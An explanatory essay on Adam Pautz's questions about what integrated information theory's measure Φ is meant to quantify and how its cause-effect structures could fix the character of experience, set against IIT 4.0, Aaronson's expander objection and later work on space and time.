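# Adam Pautz's questions for the integrated information theory of consciousness

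## What does integrated information theory claim, and how does Pautz read it?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It is meant to determine, from how the parts of a physical system act on one another, whether the system is conscious, how conscious it is and what its experience is like. "Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like for it to be in its present state. Someone tasting coffee or dreaming of a beach is conscious in this sense, but on most views someone in dreamless sleep is not.

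In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2019) argued that proponents of IIT had not yet explained their claims clearly enough for anyone to judge whether they were true, whereas most critics argue that the theory is false. Three of his six questions for them concern the "level" or "amount" of consciousness, which IIT is meant to measure. The other three concern how a physical structure determines the character of an experience, such as seeing red rather than green. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in full in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. Pautz worked from earlier versions, and the difference matters in a few places.

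### From experience to a conscious system

Tononi starts from experience, whereas the usual scientific approach starts with the brain and asks how it could produce experience. He looks for properties that every conceivable experience must have, and calls them axioms. The first, numbered zero, is that experience exists. According to the other five, every experience is intrinsic (it exists for the one who has it), specific, unitary, definite and structured.

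Albantakis and colleagues illustrate these properties with a person who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person, and it is this specific experience rather than a generic one. The left half of the view is not experienced separately from the right half. The view includes what is in front of the person but not the wall behind their head. It also has parts that are related to each other, such as the body on the bed and the bed in the room. The list leaves out space, time, mood and a sense of self because, they argue, one can conceive of experiences that lack them.

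Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, a requirement on the physical system that supports the experience. A physical system, in the theory's narrow sense, is a set of units that someone can observe and manipulate, and all that matters about the units is their cause-effect power, meaning what changes them and what they change. A table of probabilities captures this power completely by giving, for every state in which an experimenter might set the units, the chance of each possible state one step later. The postulates require that the system have causes and effects within itself, that these be specific, that they belong to the system as a whole rather than to separate parts, that the system have a definite boundary, and that its subsets have causes and effects of their own. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction.

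The first four postulates are used to identify the conscious system among all the candidates. The present state of a set of units makes some next states likelier than chance. Each possible next state is scored by p × log2(p/q), where p is its probability given the present state and q is its average probability over all the states the set might have been in. The next state with the highest score counts as the set's effect. With two on/off units, if the present state makes one next state certain where chance would give it 1/4, the score is 1 × log2(4) = 2. If the present state raises the probability only to 1/2, the score is 1/2 × log2(2) = 1/2, so a set whose influence spreads over several outcomes scores lower. A similar calculation over previous states identifies the cause.

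The next step is to test whether the set is unified by dividing it into parts, replacing the connections between the parts with random noise, and measuring how far the probabilities fall. This is repeated for every possible division to find the one that lowers the probabilities least for the number of connections it cuts. The loss across that division, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller, is the set's system integrated information, φs ("small phi"). A set with φs of zero can be divided without loss, so it cannot be conscious as one thing.

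Many overlapping sets will pass this test, but under IIT only the one with the highest φs, called a complex, is conscious. In one worked example, with three units A, B and C, the pair AB has a φs of 0.17, the full trio 0.13 and A alone 0.04, so the pair is the complex. According to IIT, the trio has no experience at all, rather than a slightly lower degree of consciousness, and C is part of the pair's surroundings.

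### The structure and its sum

The fifth postulate concerns the subsets of units within the complex. A subset contributes a "distinction" if its cause and effect within the complex are irreducible and agree with those of the whole complex. They are irreducible if they would not survive a division of the subset. A "relation" is an overlap between distinctions whose causes or effects fall on the same units in the same state. The distinctions and relations make up the complex's cause-effect structure. Each has its own value of integrated information, and the sum of those values is Φ ("big phi"), IIT's measure of the quantity of consciousness.

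These structures are far larger than the systems they come from. Three binary units form seven subsets (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC), so they allow at most 2^3 − 1 = 7 distinctions. Any group of distinctions may form a relation, and so may a single distinction if its cause and effect share a unit. That makes at most 2^7 − 1 = 127 relations. For n units, the limits are 2^n − 1 distinctions and 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations, so six units allow up to about nine billion billion relations. Actual systems fall well short of that limit. One six-unit network in the 2023 paper has 27 distinctions out of a possible 63, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. Six units in a ring, each copying its neighbour, also form a complex, but its Φ is 7.65.

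So φs and Φ have different roles, and two systems can have the same φs but different Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe two circuits of three units that both count eight inputs before producing an output. Both have a φs of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. According to IIT, the first is far more conscious than the second, although they do the same thing. By the same reasoning, the theory's authors deny that present-day computers could be conscious like us, however well they perform. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an overview from April 2026, accordingly lists φs, the cause-effect structure and Φ as three separate outputs of the calculation.

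IIT 3.0, the version current when Pautz wrote, used one quantity, Φ, for both purposes. As Tononi and Koch (2015) explain in *Consciousness*, Φ measured how much a system's whole structure changed when one cut the system at its weakest point, and the set with the highest Φ was the complex.

| | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What picks out the complex | The highest Φ | The highest φs |
| What Φ is | The change in the whole structure when one cuts the system at its weakest point | The sum of the integrated information of all distinctions and relations |
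| What fixes the quality of experience | The conceptual structure, or "quale" | The cause-effect structure, or "Φ-structure" |

Pautz roughly defines Φ as the information a complex generates "above and beyond" that of its parts, a gloss he takes from a 2008 paper by Tononi. This describes the Φ of IIT 3.0 fairly well, but in IIT 4.0 it fits φs better than Φ. Anyone applying his questions about the amount of consciousness to the current theory has to ask them about Φ, which IIT 4.0 defines as a sum.

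### What the experience is identical to

IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex in its present state, and that every property of the experience has a counterpart in that structure, with no further ingredient. Its proponents call this an explanatory identity. On this view, if a visual scene feels spread out in space, some feature of the structure must account for the spread, and similar experiences must have similar structures.

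IIT identifies an experience with the unfolded structure, not with the neurons or their firing. The 2023 paper illustrates this with a five-unit network. When all the units work and one of them, E, is on, the network has 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. Switching E off leaves 23 distinctions and lowers Φ somewhat. Disabling E so that it is stuck off leaves the pattern of activity unchanged, but the complex shrinks to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. On IIT, then, two brains with the same pattern of firing could have different experiences, because the structure depends on what the units could do as well as on what they are doing.

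This is a strong claim, and so far nobody can check it directly on a brain. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a full calculation is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units, because the number of subsets, divisions and groupings is so large. When researchers test predictions on people, they rely on simpler stand-ins for Φ or on general features of brain anatomy.

### Two claims, and a neutral reading of both

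Pautz reads the theory as making two claims. The first is that Φ determines a system's level of consciousness. The second is that an abstract structure determines the qualitative content of the system's experience, meaning what the experience presents, such as a red round thing rather than a green square one. He calls this structure the "T-shape", for "Tononi shape".

Pautz drew the notion of T-shape mainly from a 2009 paper by David Balduzzi and Tononi, in which a system of n binary units generates a shape in a space of 2^n dimensions, or eight dimensions for three units. In IIT 3.0 the corresponding object was the conceptual structure, a constellation of points in a space with one axis for each possible past state and each possible future state, or sixteen axes for three units. In IIT 4.0 it is the Φ-structure, which is defined in terms of distinctions and relations and needs no such space.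 The solid figures in the papers are projections meant to help the reader. "Shape" is therefore more of a metaphor than it was, but the object plays the same role in all three versions, and Pautz's questions about T-shape also apply to the Φ-structure.

Pautz reads both claims as neutral on the mind–body problem. A reductionist, in his terms, thinks that conscious states are identical with complex physical or functional states, and could adopt IIT by treating its principles as resting on identities. An emergentist thinks instead that conscious states depend on physical ones through special basic laws, and could adopt IIT by treating its principles as fundamental laws. In a footnote he adds that Tononi appears to favour the reductive form. He finds Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch harder to place, because Koch has called himself a "romantic reductionist" but has also written that consciousness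 is fundamentally different from the material thing that causes it.

"Neutral" was never quite the right word for Tononi's view. Tononi and Koch had already written in 2015 that an experience *is* a conceptual structure, so no law is needed to connect the two. The current position is even further from Pautz's two options, reductionism and emergentism. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) insist that the identity relates two senses of existence, not two substances or realms. On their view, experience exists absolutely, for itself, while physical existence is relative to conscious observers, who establish it by manipulating things and watching what happens. They add that only conscious entities "genuinely exist". This is not emergentism, and it is an odd sort of reductionism because it treats experience as more basic than the physical state, while reductionists ordinarily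 do the reverse.

Pautz's reading is, however, a fair account of what someone else could do with the theory. The mathematics derives a structure and a number from a table of probabilities. An emergentist can accept every step and then posit a basic law that attaches an experience to the result. But the postulates are appealing because the physical structure is supposed to account for the properties of experience, so that the unity of experience explains why the structure must be irreducible. If a brute law connects the two, there is much less reason to expect the structure to mirror the experience, and the emergentist needs another argument for preferring Φ to a rival measure.

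For the most part, Pautz's six questions do not depend on the neutral reading. He compares the first claim to the statement that mean molecular kinetic energy determines the level of heat. Whether that statement is an identity or a law, nobody can assess it without some independent understanding of "heat", and Pautz asks what provides that understanding for "level of consciousness". The second claim raises a similar problem, because even if every experience is identical to some structure, we still need to be told which structure is the experience of red. Tononi and Boly in effect concede this when they write that the feelings of space, time, objects and colours "should find correspondence" in the structure, and describe the work on objects and colours as still under way. Pautz found only one general principle for qualitative content, which he names Similarity-Congruence: experiences resemble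 one another in the same order as their T-shapes. The choice between identities and laws may matter in one respect, since a long list of unconnected laws, one per experience, looks worse than a long list of identities, which arguably need no further explanation. But predicting an unfamiliar creature's experience requires the list, or something better, in either case.

To ask these questions, Pautz assumes throughout that Φ is a precise measure and that T-shapes are well-defined physical properties. Both assumptions are generous. Barrett and Mediano deny, in the title of a paper in the same issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, that Φ is well-defined for general physical systems. Albantakis and colleagues say that one way IIT could turn out wrong is that its discrete and finite units may not be compatible with current physics. Pautz also does not challenge IIT's axioms. Someone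 could reject all of them and still find his questions good, and accepting them all does not guarantee an answer.

### Why strange predictions do not settle the matter

The best-known objection to IIT is that it implies very simple devices are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this objection a mathematical form in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). The system in his first example takes n whole numbers, each smaller than some prime p, and multiplies them by a Vandermonde matrix, a grid of successive powers. This amounts to evaluating a polynomial at n points, which is how the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs work. However the n numbers are divided into two groups, the output of each group depends on the input of the other as much as their sizes permit.

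The definition of Φ that Aaronson used required him to find the weakest division, but every division tied, so Φ had no definite value. He broke the tie by keeping half the rows of the matrix and using each twice, which gave a Φ of (n/2) log2(p), half of all the information the system holds. He noted the irony that he had raised Φ by making the system less integrated. With n at around 10^14, which he thought existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain, and n can keep increasing. He wrote that IIT therefore implies that such systems "can be unboundedly more conscious than humans are".

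Aaronson described a second kind of system, the expander graph of his title, to answer the possible objection that a matrix is an abstraction and that each logic gate in a real circuit connects to only a few others. Each gate in an expander graph also has few connections, but nobody can divide the network into two large parts without cutting a great many of them. It too would have a very high Φ.

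Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page response, which Aaronson reported in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014) as accepting the conclusion. Tononi noted that the calculation did not use the latest definition of Φ, but set that aside and agreed that a large expander graph of XOR gates (gates that switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on) would be conscious. He added that even a plain two-dimensional grid of XOR gates would be conscious. By Aaronson's reckoning, the grid is a much weaker case because its Φ grows only as the square root of the number of gates. A grid therefore needs roughly the square of the number of gates in an expander to match its Φ, while gates in a single line have a tiny Φ however many there are. Pautz at one point switches from the expander to the grid within a single argument. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the grid's Φ also grows without limit, but the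 astronomical figures apply to the Vandermonde system and the expander.

Aaronson thought the grid refuted the theory. He argued that people know what they mean by "conscious" from clear cases, so a definition that gets those cases wrong does not define consciousness, just as a thermometer that rates boiling water colder than ice does not measure temperature. Tononi replied that a theory should be tested against facts about the human brain, such as the fact that removing the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons, hardly affects a person's consciousness. Aaronson thought this was inconsistent, because if common sense can't be trusted about a grid, there is no reason to trust the common-sense view that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own.

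Pautz does not side with Aaronson. He writes that if a theory fits the data from humans and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept it despite what it implies about non-humans, since some of our best physical theories also make strange predictions. He does not say that IIT meets these conditions, and in a footnote he remarks that one can question whether there is currently any reason to believe it.

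Pautz's worry came out of the same dispute. In 2015 he attended a workshop on IIT at New York University, where Tononi and Koch spoke and Aaronson served as "official skeptic". The science writer John Horgan criticised the theory in a Scientific American post, *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, and then collected replies, including one from Pautz, in a second post, *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* (2015). Pautz later archived a version of his remarks as *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015) and developed them into the 2019 paper.

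In his remarks, Pautz supposed that a grid has ten times the Φ of your brain. IIT then implies that it has ten times your amount of consciousness, even when you are wide awake. Aaronson finds this absurd, but Pautz did not know what it meant. The grid presumably does not have ten times as many experiences as you, or hear sounds ten times as loud. Pautz considered a few such meanings in the remarks and rejected each. In the 2019 paper, he distinguishes five dimensions along which consciousness might vary and asks which of them, if any, Φ is supposed to measure.

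## What is the "level of consciousness" that Φ is supposed to measure?

Pautz puts three questions to IIT's proponents about the level of consciousness. The first (Q1) is which of his five dimensions they mean, or what else they mean if none of these. The second (Q2) is whether that dimension has a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is meaningful. Mass has one, since a two-kilogram stone has twice the mass of a one-kilogram stone. The finishing order of a race has only an ordinal scale, which shows who finished before whom but not how far apart they were. The third (Q3) is whether the dimension has an upper limit.

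Pautz imagines that drinking alcohol has halved the Φ of someone's brain. IIT then predicts that the person's level of consciousness has also halved. To test this, we would need to know what about the person's experience should have halved. Pautz compares IIT's claim to the announcement that Φ measures the "bling-value" of a system's consciousness, which we couldn't test until someone explained what bling-value is.

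His five candidates all come from ordinary experience:

| Dimension | What varies | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the content is | A noise one can barely hear | A rock concert |
| Complexity | How much the experience presents | A smell of mint | A street scene in Paris |
| Determinacy | How specific the content is | A tomato at the edge of one's view | The same tomato straight ahead |
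| Access | How much of the content reaches thought and action | A patient who may experience a face but cannot use the experience at all | Someone attending fully to a very simple experience |
| Repertoire | How many different experiences the creature could have | A snail, perhaps | An adult human |

### Ruling out the candidates

Pautz rejects both intensity and complexity as accounts of the level of consciousness. He cites Tononi's 2014 remark that someone staring at a blank wall can be "highly conscious", even though that experience is neither intense nor complex.

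That seems right for intensity, but Tononi would not accept it for complexity. Aaronson quotes Tononi as saying, in the same 2014 response, that the experience of a blank screen "contains a remarkable amount of structure". The viewer is aware at once of every location on the screen, of which locations are to the left of or above others, and of how far apart they are. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi and Boly call even an experience of pure darkness and silence "unfathomably rich". Pautz counts the properties that an experience attributes to objects and regions, so the experience of a blank wall scores low. It would score very high if one also counted every spot one could pick out and every relation between spots.

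So one kind of complexity remains a candidate, and in IIT 4.0 it looks like the most natural answer to Q1. Φ is now a sum over distinctions and relations, so the level of consciousness could be the amount of structure in an experience. In his 2015 remarks, Pautz rejected a related candidate, the amount of information an experience represents, because every experience rules out infinitely many possibilities. That objection does not apply to a finite sum. But people cannot observe the amount of structure in their own experience. Tononi and Boly admit that we often fail to notice how rich our experience is, and they infer most of that richness from what they think is required for space to feel extended. Anyone who doubts their analysis of space has little independent reason to think that this amount of structure exists.

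Determinacy and access fit a passage that Pautz quotes from Tononi and Koch's 2015 paper, which says that consciousness becomes richer as a baby grows up, and that it waxes and wanes as people become alert, drowsy, drunk or demented. When someone is heavily sedated, the contents of their experience may well become less specific, and less of that content may reach working memory. Pautz objects that determinacy and access have upper limits, whereas Φ has none. A person looking at a white wall may already see a perfectly specific shade, and a person who is wide awake may have access to the whole of a simple experience. No experience could be more determinate than the first or more accessible than the second, but if Φ measured determinacy or access, a large enough network of XOR gates would have to have one that was. Access faces the further problem that the network has no cognitive system that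 could access its contents.

That leaves repertoire, which plausibly has no upper limit and has some support in Tononi's earlier work. In 2008 he wrote that consciousness "increases in proportion to a system's repertoire of discriminable states". His example was a person who says "light" whenever a blank screen turns on. That person can distinguish the lit screen from a red screen, from each frame of every film and from any sound or smell, and Tononi held that these alternatives raise the level of consciousness.

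Pautz replies with the case of someone who loses their sense of smell while looking at a white screen. They don't notice the loss, and the screen looks the same. People do lose their sense of smell through infection, injury or stroke and still see as before. On the repertoire reading, the person's level of consciousness must have fallen because they can now have fewer experiences, even though their actual experience hasn't changed. Pautz thinks this is a very odd notion of level. IIT's proponents could deny that the experience stays the same, because on their theory losing one sense alters the others, but that is itself a substantial claim.

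Pautz's other case is a drowsy person, who Tononi and Koch say has a lower level of consciousness. The drowsy person's eyes and nose work normally, so they could presumably still have all the experiences an alert person could have. This case seems weaker to me than the smell case would seem to most readers who share the assumption Pautz makes there.

 Drowsiness may reduce how many states the brain can tell apart at that moment, even if the sense organs are sound.

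IIT's own calculations are stronger evidence against the repertoire reading. In the five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues describe, switching one unit off lowers Φ somewhat, but the network still has the same possible states and so the same repertoire of possible experiences. Tononi and Boly also use a separate term, "phenomenal differentiation", for the fact that each experience differs from a large repertoire of others.

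In a footnote, Pautz considers what he calls the inscrutable interpretation, on which we may be stuck at a single level of consciousness and unable to grasp the dimension on which it lies. He compares us to a species whose only visual experience is an occasional uniform expanse of one shade of red. Its members would have no idea that this shade belongs to a whole dimension of colours, although a neuroscientist among them might infer it. Pautz finds it odd for a theory to be about something we have no direct grasp of. He also points out that the proposal contradicts Tononi and Koch, who say that our level rises and falls with age, alcohol and sleepiness. If so, we are not stuck at one level, and we should be able to recognise at least some of the difference.

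### Does the level have to be unbounded?

Pautz answers Q2 and Q3 on IIT's behalf. IIT holds that Φ measures the level of consciousness, and Φ has a ratio scale and no upper limit, so the same must be true of the level. He adds that Aaronson assumed this when he wrote that a simple device could be "billions of times more conscious than you are", and that Tononi did not dispute it in his response.

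Pautz does not examine this step, which is safe only if the level of consciousness is proportional to Φ. The following check comes from neither him nor IIT's developers. A quantity can rise whenever Φ rises and still have a limit. For example, Φ/(1+Φ) always increases with Φ but never reaches 1. It is 0.5 when Φ is 1, 0.9 when Φ is 9 and 0.99 when Φ is 99. If this quantity were the level of consciousness, a system with a Φ of 99 would be only a tenth more conscious than one with a Φ of 9. The logarithm of Φ has no limit, but doubling Φ adds a fixed amount to it instead of doubling it.

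IIT's texts differ in how closely they tie the level of consciousness to Φ. Tononi in 2008 and Koch in 2009 wrote that the quantity or level of consciousness "corresponds to" integrated information, and Albantakis and colleagues use the same verb. Taken alone, that verb would allow the level of consciousness to be any quantity that rises with Φ. In 2015, Tononi and Koch used the slightly stronger phrase "measured by". Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, read the theory as making Φ identical to the level of consciousness, and infer that Φ must be a fundamental physical quantity, like mass and charge.

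The recent overview by Tononi and Boly supports the stronger reading. It refers to Φ itself as the quantity of consciousness and states that this quantity can grow double-exponentially with the number of units. The maximum Φ it gives is 14 for a complex of two units and about 5,000 for a complex of four. Someone could still revise IIT so that the level has a limit, but Pautz seems to be right about the theory as the overview presents it.

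A limit would not help much anyway. Tononi and Boly expect the Φ of a conscious human brain to be "hyper-astronomical". Even at a Φ of a million, halving Φ would lower Φ/(1+Φ) from 0.999999 to 0.999998, so a drowsy person with half the Φ of an alert one would be almost exactly as conscious. IIT would need some other formula, and its postulates don't specify one.

Rescaling Φ to give it an upper limit, as Φ/(1+Φ) does, would not make determinacy or access a candidate for what Φ measures. Φ/(1+Φ) approaches its limit without reaching it, whereas on Pautz's account people reach the limits of determinacy and access. If someone looking at a white wall already has a perfectly determinate experience, a system with a higher Φ cannot have a more determinate one, so determinacy does not always rise with Φ. Pautz can therefore rule out both candidates with a weaker assumption than the one he makes,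 namely that some systems have a higher Φ than a person who has reached the limit. An opponent could reply that human colour experience is never perfectly specific, since a creature with finer colour vision might see narrower shades. This reply is harder to extend to access, since it is unclear how anyone could take in more than the whole of an experience.

### Degrees of existence

Tononi and Boly take the quantity of consciousness to be "the degree of intrinsic existence", and on this view a system with more Φ exists more. They use "intrinsic existence" to mean the existence that an experience has for itself.

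Degree of existence has some connection with experience at the bottom of the scale, where a very low degree might be recognisable as feeling almost nothing. People know what it is like to drift towards sleep, and Tononi and Boly describe dreamless sleep as the main complex breaking up into many tiny ones, each of which would feel "like hardly anything at all". They compare these to a temperature of −270 °C, which is above absolute zero but not warm in any meaningful sense.

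It is much less clear what the top of the scale would be. A person who is wide awake can tell that their experience exists, which is IIT's zeroth axiom, but not how much it exists, or what it would be for another experience to exist ten times as much. Existing more cannot mean being more vivid, because Tononi and Boly list vividness among the features that other properties of the structure should explain. In one passage, they imagine a bee whose Φ is only an order of magnitude below that of a dreaming human. They conclude that there would be something it is like to be the bee, and so that it would be conscious, but they do not say what having a tenth of the human's Φ would be like.

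The phrase "degree of existence" also fits awkwardly with the rest of IIT, because the theory measures existence in two ways. To decide which of several overlapping sets of units is conscious, Tononi and Boly rely on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and they measure existence by φs. To measure the quantity of consciousness, they use Φ. Two systems can have equal φs and very different Φ, as the pair of counting circuits does. A person could not determine either value from their own experience.

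### Whether consciousness comes in degrees at all

Like Pautz, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen found talk of levels unclear in their 2016 paper *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* They criticised the general practice of ranking conditions such as wakefulness and anaesthesia on one scale, but Pautz notes that they did not turn this into an objection to IIT.

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, the philosopher Andrew Lee (2023) defends degrees of consciousness against this kind of scepticism. He argues that the best-known objections fail, that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that it does. He also gives three criteria for a property to count as degrees of consciousness. Roughly, having any of the property must coincide with being conscious (threshold), differences in its amount must be differences in consciousness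 (difference), and the ordering of systems by amount must match how similar they are with respect to consciousness (similarity).

On IIT's own terms, Φ meets these criteria reasonably well. Every complex is conscious, and two complexes with different Φ must have different structures and therefore different experiences. It is more doubtful that Φ meets the similarity criterion, because Φ is a single total for a whole structure, and two experiences with nearly equal totals need not be alike in any way their subjects could notice.

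Lee says that if Pautz is right that Φ matches no dimension of experience, then IIT is probably false. Pautz claims less, saying only that nobody has yet put forward a clear theory to assess. Lee goes further because, on Lee's general account of what "more conscious" means, the statement that Φ is the degree of consciousness is definite enough to be wrong. But Lee's conclusion depends on Φ matching nothing in experience, and Pautz's elimination does not quite establish that, because the amount of structure is still a candidate.

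Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a gradable adjective with a minimal standard, like "wet". Any amount of water makes a towel wet, and one towel can be wetter than another. If they are right, "more conscious than" is not a misuse of words. That does not answer Q1, because Pautz is asking which property Φ is supposed to measure. It does not answer Q2 either, because one towel can be wetter than another without there being any settled sense in which it is twice as wet.

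### Several measures in place of one

Adam Barrett, who wrote the 2019 paper with Mediano, has since gone some way towards agreeing with Pautz. With Borjan Milinkovic and other colleagues, in the April 2026 overview *Integrated information theory*, he acknowledges that IIT equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness, but concludes that it is "not well-defined" what aspect of experience Φ captures. They recommend describing a system's overall conscious condition along several dimensions, as Bayne, Hohwy and Owen do, and suggest three measures that one could derive from IIT:

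- the average Φ over a period, as a measure of the "intensity" of consciousness;
- how much the cause-effect structure varies over that period, as a measure of how much the contents of consciousness change;
- how complex the structure is, as a measure of the complexity of the experience.

They apply these to a large two-dimensional grid of logic gates that are all inactive. (They call it an "expander grid", though Aaronson's expander graph was a different network.) Its Φ can be very high, but its state never changes, so they argue that it would have one experience when it was first assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. That experience would be of an empty space, with no sense of time. The grid therefore scores high on average Φ, zero on variation and as low as possible on complexity, and they conclude that it has only a minimal form of consciousness.

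The second and third measures answer Pautz's question, since people can recognise how much their experience changes and how varied it is. Barrett and colleagues propose the first to make "intensity" precise, but it does not answer the question, because it is not the intensity of a loud noise and they do not describe another kind that a person could recognise. They also doubt that IIT could cover every dimension of interest, and mention the sense of self and the capacity for suffering as likely gaps.

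IIT's founders may not be able to accept this account of the grid. Tononi and Boly predict that a largely inactive cortex can support consciousness as long as its neurons remain ready to respond, and that the experience would be mainly one of space. They compare this to the experiences that long-term meditators report, of a vast and often luminous expanse without thoughts, objects or a self. An exploratory study of such meditators found that electrical activity in the brain fell during these states, which fits the prediction but does not show that the cortex was nearly silent. Tononi and Boly say that consciousness is "intensely present" in these states, whereas Barrett and colleagues treat the experience of an empty expanse as minimal, although both start from the same cause-effect structure.

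## Can the theory say which experience a system has?

Pautz's other three questions are about the character of an experience rather than its amount. Many theories of consciousness address only the question of when a physical system is conscious at all, which Pautz calls the Ignition Question. IIT is also meant to answer his Quality Question, which asks what specific experiences the system has.

Pautz argues that to say which experience a system has, a theory needs psychophysical principles, which are general rules that link a system's physical state to its experience. The principles should be complete, so that anyone who knew them and all the physical facts about a system could deduce exactly what it experiences. They should also be systematic, so that a few general rules cover many cases, as Newton's law of gravitation covers every pair of masses.

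### What a scientist could deduce about Karl

Pautz imagines an unfamiliar organism called Karl and a scientist who knows every physical fact about him. Karl encounters three objects in turn. The scientist works out the T-shape that Karl's brain generates each time and finds that the first T-shape is more like the second than like the third. By Similarity-Congruence, Karl's first experience is also more like his second than like his third. But that would be true whether Karl saw two reds and then a green, saw two greens and then a red, or smelled two kinds of citrus and then mint.

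Karl then hears two tones, the second 10 decibels stronger than the first. An increase of that size roughly doubles how loud a tone sounds to humans, and Pautz supposes the same is true of Karl. The scientist could not deduce this either, because Similarity-Congruence only orders experiences by resemblance, which doesn't determine whether one tone sounds twice as loud as another.

Balduzzi and Tononi suggested in 2009 that different kinds of experience might correspond to different kinds of sub-shape. For example, colours might be pyramids pointing in different directions, and sounds might be very different shapes. A scientist who knew this could tell that Karl was seeing colours. But if the only other rule was that similar pyramids go with similar colours, the scientist still could not tell which colours he was seeing.

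A long list would specify which experience a system has by pairing one pyramid with a particular shade of red, another with a particular shade of green, and so on for every experience any creature could have. The list would be complete but not systematic, and Pautz finds it hard to believe that each possible experience has its own basic principle. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and sounds vary in loudness, so he expects some physical quantity to vary with each of these. His fourth question (Q4) is what principles based on T-shape could be both complete and systematic.

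The philosopher Kelvin McQueen suggested to Pautz that the loudness of a sound might depend on the "extent" of its T-shape. Pautz was not sure what "extent" meant. In IIT 4.0, it could mean the sum of the integrated information of the distinctions and relations that correspond to the sound. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi and Boly connect the degree to which a part of the structure exists with the degree to which a content exists within an experience. But they do not equate this with loudness, and their account does not imply that it would double for a tone 10 decibels stronger.

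### Does neuroscience do better?

Pautz agrees with IIT that the character of an experience depends on what happens inside the brain, not on the objects outside it. But he thinks that ordinary neuroscience, which looks at how neurons fire, has made more progress in explaining it. Among the studies he cites are these:

- Timmermann and colleagues (2001) applied painful laser pulses to people's hands and recorded the magnetic fields that their brains produced. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, closely followed the people's ratings of the pain.
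- Howard and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains while they smelled various substances. Substances that produced similar patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex also smelled alike. The pattern for one form of limonene, for instance, was closer to the pattern for citral than to the pattern for carvone, and so was its smell.
- Bohon and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in a visual area of macaque monkeys and mapped the responses so that similar ones lay close together. The responses to different hues formed a circle in the order of the colour wheel, and closely matched people's judgements of which colours look alike.

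Pautz admits that such studies do not provide a complete set of principles, but he thinks they suggest some rough ones, such as that the intensity of an experience depends on firing rates. He hopes researchers will find precise rules for colour, smell and pain.

This comparison somewhat overstates the case for neuroscience. The smell and colour studies found that similar neural patterns go with similar experiences, which is Similarity-Congruence with firing patterns in place of T-shapes. With only those results, the scientist would be no better able to tell whether Karl was smelling lemons or seeing reds. The pain study is more useful because it relates a quantity in the brain to a quantity in experience, which is the kind of rule needed for Karl's two tones. But the rule concerns a region of the human brain, and Karl may not have a similar region. Neuroscience's clearest advantage is that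 researchers have measured the firing patterns, whereas nobody can calculate the T-shape of a brain.

### Why space might feel extended

Since then, IIT's developers have tried to derive some general features of experience from the structure of simple systems. They began with space because people can partly analyze their experience of it by introspection. Someone looking at an empty night sky can pick out a spot of any size, anywhere in it. Every spot overlaps itself and contains smaller spots or lies within larger ones. If two spots partly overlap, their overlap is also a spot, and so is the area they cover together. Haun and Tononi (2019) argued in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* that these relations make the sky feel extended.

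They then looked for a physical system whose cause-effect structure contains the same relations. Their model is a row of eight on/off units, A to H, in which each unit affects itself and its immediate neighbours. When every unit is off, 133 of the 255 possible subsets contribute a distinction, which is an irreducible cause and effect within the system. For example, CDE and DEF each contribute one, as do their overlap, DE, and their union, CDEF. Barrett and colleagues explain that a run of neighbours like these contributes a distinction because any way of dividing it cuts a connection.

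In the row, 118 of the 133 distinctions overlap others in the way that spots do. Haun and Tononi also tried a network with the same number of units and connections, but with the connections scrambled. It had 153 distinctions, but only one met the same condition on overlaps. So the pattern depends on how the units are connected, and many areas towards the back of the human cortex have grid-like connections.

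This partly answers Q4, and it goes beyond Similarity-Congruence. If the scientist found a structure of this kind in Karl, they could conclude without a list that something in his experience felt extended. They could not yet tell whether he was seeing a surface or feeling one against his skin, because Haun and Tononi hold that visual space and bodily space are extended in the same way.

A sceptic might say that groups of units in a row inevitably overlap like stretches of a line, so the match is just elementary geometry. Tononi and Boly reply that people derived geometry from their experience of space. That may explain why geometry describes the experience so well, but it does not show that a system whose parts are related in this way feels extended. The argument still relies on IIT's general identity claim to show that.

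### Why time might seem to flow

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, applied the same method to time. When the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony arrives, a listener still hears the first three as having just happened. Comolatti and colleagues describe this experience as made up of "moments" of various lengths, which overlap and contain one another much as spots do. Unlike spots, moments have a direction, since each seems to slip away from now towards then.

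The model is a row of seven units, each of which affects its neighbour on one side more strongly (connection strength 0.6) than its neighbour on the other (0.1). As a result, a group's cause and effect lie over slightly different units. CDEF, for instance, has its cause over DEF and its effect over CDE. Of the 127 possible groups of units, 79 contribute distinctions, and those made up of neighbouring units are related to one another as moments are, with their causes shifted towards now and their effects towards then.

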